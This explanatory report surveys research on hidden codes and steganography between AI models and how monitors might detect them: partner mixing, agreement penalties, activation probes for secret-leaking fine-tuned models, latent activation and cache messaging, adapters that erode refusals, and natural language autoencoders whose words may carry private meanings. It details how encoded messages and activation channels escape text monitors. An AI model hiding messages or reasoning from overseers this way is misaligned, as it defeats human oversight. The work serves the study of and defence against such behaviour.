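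### Changing communication partners

Paraphrasing tries to remove codes that already exist. Another approach is to arrange training so that a private convention doesn't pay.

Suppose ten senders and ten receivers play the game with five animals, all of them start with ordinary English words, and training pairs them at random. One sender then swaps "dog" and "cat", and one receiver adapts. These two are right every time they are paired, but the sender is right only 60% of the time with each of the other nine receivers, so it averages 64%. If it had kept using English, it would have averaged 96%, losing points only with the receiver that had changed. A sender with many partners therefore scores higher by using English, because everyone else uses it, while a sender in a fixed pair has no such advantage.

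Using one network for several tasks can work similarly. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) studies an instructor network that writes instructions in English and an executor network that carries them out. The paper proves that in one of Lewis's signalling games, training on several tasks can eliminate drift in what the messages mean.

The paper also tests the idea in MiniRTS, a two-player strategy game in which the instructor can tell the executor to build a certain type of unit. The researchers measured how often the executor built something else and summed these rates across unit types. The total was 2.98 after training on the original game alone and 1.98 after training on the original and two other versions. Adding the other versions thus reduced the drift by about a third, well short of what is provably possible in the simpler game.

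According to *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, the extra tasks improved the networks' play, and the networks learned efficiently from their experience. The developer must set up several tasks or train several networks, and the networks must share a human language from the start. Networks that begin with meaningless symbols would also settle on a common code, but people might not be able to read it.

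Mixing partners can fail if all the networks drift toward the same hidden encoding. This may be more likely when they are copies of one language model, as Carmeli and colleagues' results with GPT-4o suggest. Partners from different developers are therefore probably a better safeguard.

Mixing should also be weaker against codes that add information without changing what the words mean. If a sender uses "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, receivers that can't decode the difference treat the words as synonyms and lose nothing. If one receiver in ten can decode it, the code earns extra reward in only a tenth of the games, so it may take longer to develop, but training doesn't penalize the sender for using it.

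The same model writes and reads a chain of thought, so there is no obvious partner to replace. One workaround would be to stop the model partway and have a different model finish the reasoning, so that the first model earns reward only for reasoning another model can use. If the second model were much weaker, though, many answers would get worse for reasons unrelated to any hidden code.

### Requiring agreement with another model and with the past

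*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, a forum post, proposes using disagreement between two models to find and remove their codes. Its example is a hypothetical agent that plans ahead in a game and, while planning, has to turn its internal state into written notes and back again. The agent benefits from packing extra information into the notes. The post assumes that a paraphraser is already in place, and the proposed method is meant to remove what the paraphraser misses.

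One proposed defence is to train two agents with different data and different starting points. Both first learn to use human language, so they should use ordinary words in much the same way. Their hidden codes will probably differ, because no particular code is the obvious choice. What the two agents share should therefore be mostly human language.

Joining the agents and training them together would help only briefly. Neither could read the other's code at first, but they would soon develop a shared one. The post instead suggests saving a copy of each agent from time to time. Training would then heavily penalise an agent for any passage that its own earlier copy or the other agent's saved copy would be unlikely to write. It would also penalise long notes, so dropping the coded passages should be the easiest way for an agent to improve its score.

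An agent needs to be compared with both copies because it would learn the other agent's code if it only had to resemble that agent, and it could keep the code it already had if it only had to resemble its own past. A code could still emerge, but only if both agents happened to develop it in the same way.

The effect of this defence depends on how likely a passage has to be. Suppose both saved copies would write "big" half the time and "large" half the time. If 50% is likely enough, the agent can hide one bit in the choice without any penalty, and Ray expected codes to develop in these free choices. If every word must have a probability above 50%, at most one word can pass at each point, so the agents can't hide anything in the wording of their notes. But they also couldn't report anything surprising, because an observation that only one of them had made would look just as unlikely to the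 other as a code, even if it was true and important.

Another problem, raised in the post itself, is that the penalty may remove the code from the notes without removing the mechanism behind it. The code could then return quickly when training goes back to rewarding useful notes. The post suggests applying both kinds of training at the same time and updating the saved copies regularly, though this would require finding the right balance between them.

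This proposal has no experimental results, but the post outlines two possible tests. In one, two networks would compress pictures of faces into a few numbers, each meant to stand for a feature such as skin tone or the angle of the face, to see whether the penalty can stop them from storing other details in the same numbers. In the other, an agent would take notes on some facts about a game and have an incentive to hide other facts in them. The proposal depends on separately trained networks hiding information in different ways, and both tests would show whether they do. However, according to the post, there may be "natural" hiding places that both networks would find.

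### Probing the sender's activations

A monitor with access to the sender's internal workings can look for hidden information before it becomes text. One simple tool for this is a linear probe, which makes a prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The monitor trains the probe on examples where the right answer is known.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, published in January 2026, tests probes on models that an attacker has fine-tuned to leak secrets. Each model reads a prompt containing a four-letter secret, then writes 32 tokens of fluent text. Each token carries one bit, and only someone with the attacker's key should know which tokens stand for 0 and which for 1.

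To pick the kind of token that encodes the next bit of the secret, a model needs some information about that bit in its last layers. An unmodified model also processes the secret in the prompt but doesn't need it to choose the next word. If a probe can find the secret in the last layers of a suspect model much more easily than in those of the unmodified model, the suspect model is probably using the secret to choose its tokens.

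The researchers compared models on 1,000 secrets, in prompts of a kind that the fine-tuned models hadn't seen. They first assumed that the defender had worked out which tokens stood for 0 and 1. For most of the codes, the probes predicted 95% to 100% of the bits correctly from the last layer of a fine-tuned model, compared with about 60% for an unmodified one. In the middle layers, the probes' accuracy differed little between the two.

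They also tried a harder case, in which the defender suspected a leak but knew nothing about the code. The probes had to predict a numerical representation of the secret directly from the activations. The probes were still more accurate on the fine-tuned models, but by less than when predicting the bits. Overall, the paper reports that probes recovered secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy from fine-tuned models than from unmodified ones.

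In a further test, the researchers scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text, even with the key. Probes for individual bits distinguished the fine-tuned models from the originals in only three of eight cases. Probes for the secret itself did so in all but one case, in which the attacker had retrained all of Ministral-8B's weights. Activations can therefore contain signs of a leak even when the secret can't be recovered from the text.

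Linear probes need little computing power, but they require access to the model's weights, so a company that uses someone else's model over the internet can't use this defence. The defender also needs a clean version of the same model for comparison. The paper compares the leaking models only with the unmodified originals, not with models that had harmless fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish how often the method would raise a false alarm. According to the paper, an attacker might also train a model specifically to evade linear probes.

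The method is harder to use when no attacker has planted the code. In the experiment, the researchers chose the secrets, so they could train a probe to look for them. With hidden reasoning, a defender could train such a probe only for tasks with known intermediate results, such as the running totals in Schulz and colleagues' tests. If a model were hiding a plan, the defender would first have to guess what the plan might be about and collect examples of it.

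Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an extension to groups of agents, which combines signs of deception from each agent's activations to detect collusion. It looks for deception in general rather than a particular secret. They caution that it is unclear how well such methods work when agents behave differently than they did in the examples, as agents trying to avoid detection may well do.

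## Messages sent as activations instead of text

Probing a sender's activations can reveal information before the sender writes it into a text message. In latent communication, one model passes its activations or KV cache directly to another, with no text message. The main attraction is speed. To send text, a model has to run once for every token it writes, and the receiver then has to process all those tokens, whereas an activation is ready as soon as the sender has read its input.

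### Handing over one activation

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, describe one of the simplest methods. In one of their games, the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver reads "Which country is Alice located in?" The exchange has four steps:

1. The receiver processes its question up to layer 26 and pauses.
2. The sender processes its sentence up to layer 26 and stops there.
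3. The program copies the sender's activation at the last position of its sentence over the receiver's activation at the last position of the question.
4. The receiver runs its remaining layers and writes its answer, which should be "Greece".

Only one of the receiver's activations changes, so the receiver keeps the rest of its question. Neither model needs training. Ramesh and Li also tried adding or averaging the two activations, but both did worse than replacement, possibly because the result was unlike what the receiver's later layers normally process.

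With two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the receiver named the right country 78% of the time when it was given the sender's activations, 69% when it was given a message in English, and 0% when it was given nothing. A single model that read both the sentence and the question scored 84%. Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 by trying many pairs of layers on this game and one other, so the 78% is probably a little too high.

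They also compared passing an activation with a written debate on seven reasoning tests. Both models read the same question, and in the debate each model answered, read the other's answer and revised its own. Passing an activation scored higher on five tests and tied on one. The "27% improvement" that the paper reports is the relative gain on the formal logic test, where passing an activation scored 47% and the debate scored 37%. The debate scored higher on school maths problems, 75% to 64%, perhaps because writing lets models work through the steps.

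Some of the gains are puzzling. A small Qwen model that solved only 20% of the maths problems by itself raised a Llama model's score from 58% to 75%, even though its activation had not been converted to the Llama model's format. Since the Qwen model was so weak, the Llama model may not have been using what the activation contained.

### Passing a whole cache

A KV cache covers every layer and position, so it can convey much more than one activation. But models with different designs store different keys and values, so the receiver usually needs an adapter, a trained component that converts the sender's cache into a usable form.

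In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), both models read the same question and build their own caches. For each layer of the receiver, the adapter computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiver's cache. A trained gate can switch the correction off in layers where it doesn't help. The receiver then answers from the corrected cache. Training changes the adapter but neither language model.

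The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 sender with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen3 receiver with 0.6 billion. All four tests are multiple-choice.

| Test | Receiver alone | With text | With cache | Time with text | Time with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 35.5% | 41.0% | 42.9% | 1.52 s | 0.40 s |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 39.2% | 44.0% | 52.6% | 0.81 s | 0.30 s |
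| ARC-Challenge (science) | 41.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% | 1.00 s | 0.36 s |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 32.0% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 1.51 s | 0.34 s |

Combining the caches saves time mostly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. On MMLU-Redux, writing an average message of 80 tokens took 1.3 seconds, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because an adapter with 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver, could improve the answers without conveying anything from the sender. When Fu and colleagues used the same model as both sender and receiver, it scored 42.2% on MMLU-Redux, less than a percentage point below its score with a different sender.

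Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, studied what happens when the receiving model can't see the question. They had a Qwen3 model pass its cache to a copy of itself, with parts of the cache deleted. When the copy could also read the question, it scored 88% on school maths with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts, compared with 92% with all of them. When it had only the cache, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts.

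They therefore trained their adapter to convert the whole cache. In the first phase, the adapter learned to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have built by reading the text itself. In the second, it learned to help the receiver answer correctly, sometimes with the question in view and sometimes without.

The system solved 82% of problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, using an 8-billion-parameter sender and a 4-billion-parameter receiver that never saw the question. When the sender wrote a text message instead, the models solved 63%, even though the receiver could also read the question, and used about five times as much computation. But the adapter, unlike the text system, had been trained on problems of this kind. When both models could see the question, text did better than activations on MMLU-Redux, which was not part of the training, and in most comparisons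 using medical questions.

Some methods skip the adapter. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of two Qwen3 models by linear interpolation, which requires the caches to have the same dimensions. It reports that the blend can do better than either model alone and that the first token arrives sooner than with text.

### Fifteen bits and 40,000 bits

Supporters of latent communication often argue that text discards most of what a model has computed. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Liu (2026), estimates a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state, the activation one layer passes to the next, at about 40,000 bits.

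The first figure is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A token chosen from 32,768 carries at most 15 bits, and one chosen from 100,000 carries at most about 17. The second figure is a storage size, the number of dimensions multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Liu describes a state of at least 4,096 32-bit numbers, which would take at least 131,072 bits. A smaller state of 2,560 16-bit numbers would take 40,960 bits, which is closer to the second figure.

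A message's storage size is only an upper limit on the information it carries, and usually a very loose one. The sender computes its activation from its input. If the input is 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2³³² possible inputs and at most that many possible activations, so the activation can carry at most about 332 bits, however many bits it takes to store. The same limit applies to the cache.

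The comparison is also between one token and a whole activation, although messages contain many tokens. At 17 bits per token, the 80-token messages in Fu and colleagues' test could hold up to 1,360 bits.

An activation can still be more useful than the text it came from, because the sender has already done some of the computation. For example, after the sender processes the sentence about the Acropolis, the activation may represent Greece in a form that the receiver's later layers can use directly. This gain in usable information depends on what the receiver can do with the activation and has little to do with its size.

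*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The experiment used diffusion language models, which start with a mostly blank answer and revise it repeatedly. Each message consisted of four lists of 128 numbers, or 8,192 bits of storage. In one task, the first message only had to specify which of ten table slots the other model should look up, which takes 3.3 bits.

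### Swapping the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of a message. The message may help simply by giving the receiver more to compute with, as meaningless filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 with multiplication. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, test for this by changing the message just before it enters the receiver and leaving everything else alone. The receiver answers each question under four conditions:

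- with no message;
- with the sender's message about that question;
- with the sender's message about another question from the same test, of similar length;
- with a message that the receiver produced itself about that question, using the same amount of computation.

They make five measurements. The first compares the receiver's accuracy when it gets the right message with its accuracy when it gets the wrong one, and the second compares its accuracy with the sender's message and with its own. Two more measure how far the receiver's predictions shift when the right message is removed or replaced with the wrong one. The last doesn't involve the receiver, and tests whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer was correct.

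The audit is meant to work for many kinds of latent message, but Zhang and Emu report results for only one method, LatentMAS. Instead of writing out its reasoning, the sender feeds its last activation back in as its next input, then passes on its cache. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

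| Test and model | Right message compared with none | Wrong message compared with none | Right message compared with wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On MATH-500, the larger model gained 10 points from a message about the problem it was solving and 8 from a message about a different problem, so most of the gain did not come from information about the problem. On GSM8K, the content of the messages raised the smaller model's score by about 5 points, but something else about receiving a message lowered it by 6, so the total effect was close to zero. Each test used between 40 and 100 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

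A message also didn't always have to come from a second model to be useful. On GSM8K, the smaller receiver did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. On MATH-500, the larger receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, though a message about the wrong problem worked nearly as well as the sender's.

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar swap on Cache-to-Cache, with a starker result. On ARC-Challenge, the system scored 15.4 points more than the receiver alone, but replacing each message with one about an unrelated question lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Across five combinations of method and test, including two with LatentMAS, the swap never changed the score by more than 0.6 points. As the Cache-to-Cache senders grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, their own accuracy rose by about 30 points, but the system's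 rose by only 3.5. Most of the system's improvement over the receiver alone apparently came from the adapter.

Wu and colleagues then designed a method, Draft-KV, in which the message's content does matter. The sender first writes a draft answer, and the adapter passes on the keys and values from the draft instead of those from the question. In training, the receiver first learns to reproduce a text from the message alone, so that it can read the sender's states before it has to use them.

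With an 8-billion-parameter sender, a 0.5-billion-parameter receiver scored 78.0% on MMLU-Redux. It scored 37.5% alone and 36.4% with messages about other questions, so almost all of the gain depended on receiving the right message. In a test with a smaller sender, swapping in messages about other questions made almost no difference when the messages contained keys and values from the question instead of the draft. The receiver already had the question as input, so the useful part of the message was the sender's work on the answer.

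Content also matters when the receiver lacks a fact. In Ramesh and Li's game, the receiver could find out where Alice was only from the message. Gazzaev and colleagues gave each of two models one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with messages about other questions, so it evidently relied on their content. In the task with the table, when the researchers changed an entry on the sender's side, the receiver gave the new entry every time. The researchers had trained these messages to represent the slot, table entry or answer that the receiver needed, so the results show that such a channel can work, but not that models would develop one themselves.

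A swap test is useful to a monitor because it doesn't require translating the messages. If swapping the messages doesn't change the answers, they probably contain little that matters for the task being tested. If the answers do change, the monitor knows that the messages carried information that affected them, but still has to find out what that information was.

### Trained links and refusals

Adapters can also change how safely a system behaves. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) connected frozen language models with adapters that convert one model's activations into input for the next. They trained the adapters only on harmless maths problems, then sent the systems harmful requests from four standard safety tests.

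The table gives the average score, from 0 to 100, for complying with those requests. The first two columns compare text with links trained on harmless examples. The other columns show the links' scores when about 10% of the training examples were harmful, after the researchers deliberately rewarded the links for harmful answers, and after they retrained those same links to be safe.

| System | Text | Harmless training | 10% harmful examples | Rewarded for harm | After repair |
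|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 | 55.9 | 53.6 | 11.4 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 69.6 | 95.9 | 2.5 |

Even harmless training made all three systems less safe, although the language models themselves hadn't changed. In the two-model system, the probability that the receiver began its answer with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the link. The receiver could still refuse when the researchers forced its first word to be "Sorry", which lowered the compliance score from 31.1 to 1.6.

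Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the links learned to push the receiver towards answering because the training rewarded correct answers and never refusals. If so, the problem comes partly from the training rather than from the use of activations itself. Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals, and the text systems in this comparison had no extra training. Still, a developer who tested each model separately would have missed the problem.

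Ordinary performance tests might not reveal a deliberate attack either. When the researchers rewarded harmful and useful answers together, the system with two experts became the most harmful and also got slightly better at maths. In another experiment, they used harmful examples to alter just one expert's link, which did nearly as much damage as altering both.

The repair also changed only the links. It reduced the average score across all nine combinations of system and attack from 70.3 to 4.8, below the level after harmless training. Maths accuracy was about the same as with the original links, and accuracy on hard science questions was about 3 points lower. An overseer who controls the links can therefore make a system much safer without being able to read what passes through them, as long as the safety tests cover the behaviour that matters.

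### What a monitor can still read

A message sent as activations can be unreadable without steganography. A steganographic text has an innocent meaning that can mislead the monitor, while a list of 2,560 numbers has no everyday meaning. The monitor knows that the message exists and can copy every number in it, but can't tell what it is about, as with an encrypted letter. This can happen even if the sender has no reason to hide anything and training doesn't reward secrecy.

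Sending messages as activations has one advantage for the monitor, who won't mistake them for harmless text. But rewriting the message, the main defence for text, has no obvious equivalent for activations. To rewrite activations without changing their meaning, a paraphraser would have to know which parts of them carry the meaning. Methods that translate activations into English are meant to provide this knowledge.

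Another option is to send only part of each message as activations. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models to give their explanations as six activation-like lists of numbers and their answers in English. In their main test, three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's messages and answered again. They generated an average of 72 tokens per question, counting the lists, and got 57.8% right. Models trained on the same data that wrote everything out averaged 505 tokens and got 58.4% right.

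With this design, a monitor can read each model's conclusion in every round, see which models changed their answers, and compare their stated commitments with their later actions. The models can also work with others that use only text. But the monitor can't read the models' reasons, including any argument that leads another model to change its answer, because these are sent as activations. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this channel "remains opaque".

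This seriously weakens oversight, because text that contains no harmful plan is no longer reassuring. A model that can reason in activations could also plan in them while writing an ordinary answer. Mou and colleagues' models can still write an explanation if asked, but that explanation is new text and may not match what the activations conveyed.

Draft-KV's designers were aiming for accuracy, but their method also gives a monitor more to read. The sender first writes a complete draft in ordinary text, then processes the question and the draft together to produce the keys and values it passes on. A monitor who keeps both texts and has access to the sender can recompute the whole message. The sender can therefore add information to the message only through its choice of words in the draft, so the monitor again has to read text that might contain a code.

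## Translating activations into English and checking for a private code

A monitor who can't read an activation could have another network translate it into English. The translation is hard to check because nobody has a correct one to compare it with. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a network that translates the English back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the English must have carried much of the original's information.

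Together, the two networks form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An ordinary autoencoder compresses data into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the data from that list. In an NLA, an English description replaces the list, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. The networks are therefore a sender and a receiver in a version of Lewis's signalling game, and the monitor is an outsider who reads their messages. Like other networks that train together, the two could come to use words in ways the monitor doesn't expect.

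### From numbers to English and back

Anthropic describes an NLA as using three copies of one language model. The target model is the one the monitor wants to understand, and training leaves it unchanged. The verbaliser turns one of its activations into an English explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. A round trip has four steps:

1. The target model processes a text. The researchers take its activation at one position, from a middle or late layer, and rescale the list of numbers to a length of 1.
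2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program puts the activation, multiplied by a constant, where that token's own numbers would go.
3. The verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, usually as four or five short paragraphs.
4. The reconstructor reads only this explanation. It consists of the target model's layers up to the one that supplied the activation, plus a small trained step that converts its last activation into an estimate of the original.

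For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next one, the verbaliser's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". The explanation also contained invented details, including a white jacket.

Training tries to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original activation h. The loss is the squared error:

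L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To calculate it, a program subtracts each number in ĥ from the matching number in h, squares the differences and adds them up. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and one no better than guessing the average has an FVE of 0. FVE measures how numerically close the reconstruction is to the original activation, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean the explanation contains 70% of the facts the activation represents.

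### Training the sender and the receiver

Training was unstable when both networks started as plain copies of the target model. The verbaliser had never been given a later layer's activation in place of a token, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both networks a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each text by describing the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

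Claude wrote these summaries without seeing the activations, so they are guesses about what a model might represent at that point. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

The next stage trains the two networks together. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several explanations and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the explanations that led to the smallest errors. In the same step, regression on these explanations moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the original activation. The verbaliser learns only from the score of each complete explanation, so a code can't grow through tiny adjustments to the message as it did in CycleGAN.

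A penalty discourages the verbaliser from departing from ordinary language. It is based on the KL divergence between the verbaliser's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* defines the rest of the reward as the negative logarithm of the squared error, so halving the error always raises the reward by the same amount. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing the logarithm slowed training but produced better-written explanations at the same FVE.

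Joint training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Smaller pairs of models need less computing time. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a baseline for Qwen3-8B that trained for 500 rounds, with eight explanations for each activation.

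### Why the text could stop being English

The loss depends on the original activation and the reconstruction, not on whether the text between them is readable. A string of random-looking letters would score just as well as a clear paragraph if the reconstructor had learned to interpret it. At up to 17 bits per token, 500 tokens also leave plenty of room for a code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this in early experiments without the warm start, when some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE had gone up. With the warm start and the penalty, the explanations stayed readable, but the writing quality still fell steadily during training. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce steganography, though they haven't observed it.

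The verbaliser could also earn a high score by copying the text the target model just read. A monitor could read the copy but would learn nothing new from it. Some explanations do quote the text, but they can't reproduce all of it, because the researchers used texts longer than the 500-token limit.

The warm start has a lasting effect on the content of the explanations. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers gave a Qwen2.5-7B pair a warm start on entirely implausible statements. After joint training, 99.3% of the pair's statements were still implausible. Denamganaï reports that its FVE was still 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal pair. The reconstructor had evidently learned to recover the activation from text that would mislead anyone who took it literally.

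The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the verbaliser close to what it learned in the warm start. Even after a good warm start, the penalty leaves some room for a code in the choice between synonyms, as Ray pointed out for chains of thought.

### Rewording the explanations

To look for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanations before the reconstructor read them. They paraphrased some, shuffled the bullet points in others and translated others into French. If the exact wording had carried much extra information, these changes would have greatly reduced the FVE. The changes caused only small drops, which didn't grow as training went on.

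Two other changes reduced the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory statements to make the explanation more coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both removed content, so you would expect a drop even without a code. But removing the contradictions would also have lowered the FVE if the networks were using false or contradictory details as code words, so this result doesn't show whether they were.

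In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) made similar changes to explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score here is the similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unaltered explanations scored 0.84, and the table shows how much of that remained after the changes.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
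|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies mostly on the meaning of the content words. Shuffling damages ordinary English, so the large loss it causes isn't necessarily a sign of a code in the word order. A person who saw the words of "the user corrects the assistant" in random order wouldn't know who had corrected whom. Denamganaï, who found a similar pattern, nevertheless concludes that any convention in the Qwen pair concerns word order more than word choice.

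Denamganaï's test did find a slight advantage for the verbaliser's own vocabulary. When the same amount of wording was replaced, another model's paraphrases damaged the reconstruction somewhat more than words the verbaliser itself had ranked as likely alternatives. A typical paraphrase by the other model moved the reconstruction only 2% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation, compared with 15% for shuffling. But about one paraphrase in 20 moved it more than a quarter of the way, although a judge had found no change in meaning. A person reading the text couldn't tell which paraphrases would do this.

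The small average drops are good evidence that these pairs don't store much of the activation in synonyms, punctuation or the order of bullet points. Whatever they do store there could still be important, because a yes-or-no fact that matters greatly to an overseer might account for very little of the variance in an activation. Training would give the pair little reward for encoding such a fact, which makes a code for it less likely but still possible.

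Rewording also can't detect a code carried by meaning, such as the choice of topic, because a faithful paraphrase or translation would preserve it.

### Swapping two words

Denamganaï proved that even a perfect reconstruction score can't show that the words have their ordinary meanings. Suppose a verbaliser writes just one word, "test" when the target model represents a request as a likely test and "real" when it represents the request as genuine. The reconstructor turns each word into an activation, with a squared error of 0.1 for "test" and 0.3 for "real".

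Suppose we now swap the two words in everything the verbaliser writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else. The table shows the result.

| What the target model represents | Original word | Error | Word after the swap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a test | test | 0.1 | real | 0.1 |
| A genuine request | real | 0.3 | test | 0.3 |

The reconstructor ends up with the same words as before, so it produces the same activations, and the FVE and every other score based on the reconstructions are unchanged. But the swap takes a monitor who reads the words at face value from being right every time to being wrong every time.

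The general proof works in the same way. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent relabelling of texts that never gives two texts the same label. The new verbaliser applies V and then σ. The new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling, and then R. The complete round trip is

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where the step on the right of each ∘ comes first. The two relabellings cancel out. Denamganaï also proves that a monitor reading the relabelled text does exactly as well as one who reads the original text but gives the words their relabelled meanings. How much a monitor learns therefore depends on whether the monitor and the networks share a convention, which the reconstruction score can't reveal.

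A swap in meaning could also pass the rewording tests if it were consistent across synonyms and languages. If the reconstructor reversed the meaning of "real" but not of "genuine", a paraphrase that replaced one with the other would change the score and expose the swap. If it also reversed "genuine" and the French "réel", neither the paraphrase nor the translation would change the score.

The proof is about the score, however, and doesn't show that training would lead to such a swap. A pair that starts out writing "test" in its usual sense would incur the KL penalty by switching to "real", and its reconstructions would be no better, so training wouldn't favor the change. The same is true of the pair in the five-animal game that starts with English. A private convention is more likely to develop if it conveys something that the ordinary wording leaves out. Denamganaï also notes that the proof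 doesn't rule out a correlation between good reconstruction and readable text among the NLAs that training produces.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provides some evidence that the words keep their usual meanings. They edited the explanation for the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the target model's own activation. When the change was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. But if the networks had been using "mouse" to mean something else, the edit probably wouldn't have made the target model write about mice.

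In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised and changed the model's activation to match, and the model then gave odd numbers more often. This kind of test can expose a swapped meaning because it checks the words against the target model's behaviour, which doesn't depend on any agreement between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. However, it covers only the words that researchers think to edit.

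### False details that carried information

Dingeto found that private codes developed in small experimental NLAs. The target models were eight-layer networks trained on stories with a fixed template. Each story introduced a character, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from a point after the object but before the activity, so the activation couldn't contain the activity or the ending.

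In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser wrote that she was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint and find a shell, yet its description got a reconstruction score of 0.94 out of 1. Dingeto changed one word at a time to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. Changing "Mia", which was correct, lowered the score by only 0.01. Changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11 and changing "paint" by 0.14, even though the activation couldn't have contained Mia's activity. The verbaliser was evidently using these false details to pass other information about the activation to the reconstructor.

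Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs with the standard training method. Dingeto confirmed that they were private by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's explanations. Changing the details that carried codes affected the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the new one. The new reconstructor still responded to changes in true details that the original used, so it wasn't simply bad at using explanations.

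The setup for these networks encouraged codes much more than a typical NLA's does. The template made the verbaliser name an activity even when it had no information about one, so that word could be used for something else. The networks were also tiny and lacked the broad training in English that might keep a word's meaning fixed. In the released Qwen pair, Dingeto found that changing a specific claim had a detectable effect on the reconstruction only about 2% of the time. The test misses some real effects, but the result gives little sign that false details served as code words in that pair.

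Dingeto also tried to prevent the codes by training the target model further, so that it kept chosen facts in a form that a linear probe could read. New NLAs trained on the modified target models reported the chosen facts almost perfectly, and none of the five runs developed a code. To use this defence, developers must have access to the target model's training and decide which facts matter, and only those facts are protected.

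### Borrowing another pair's reconstructor

Denamganaï used the same kind of replacement to look for private conventions in two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. Denamganaï tested each reconstructor on explanations from its own verbaliser and from the other NLA's verbaliser.

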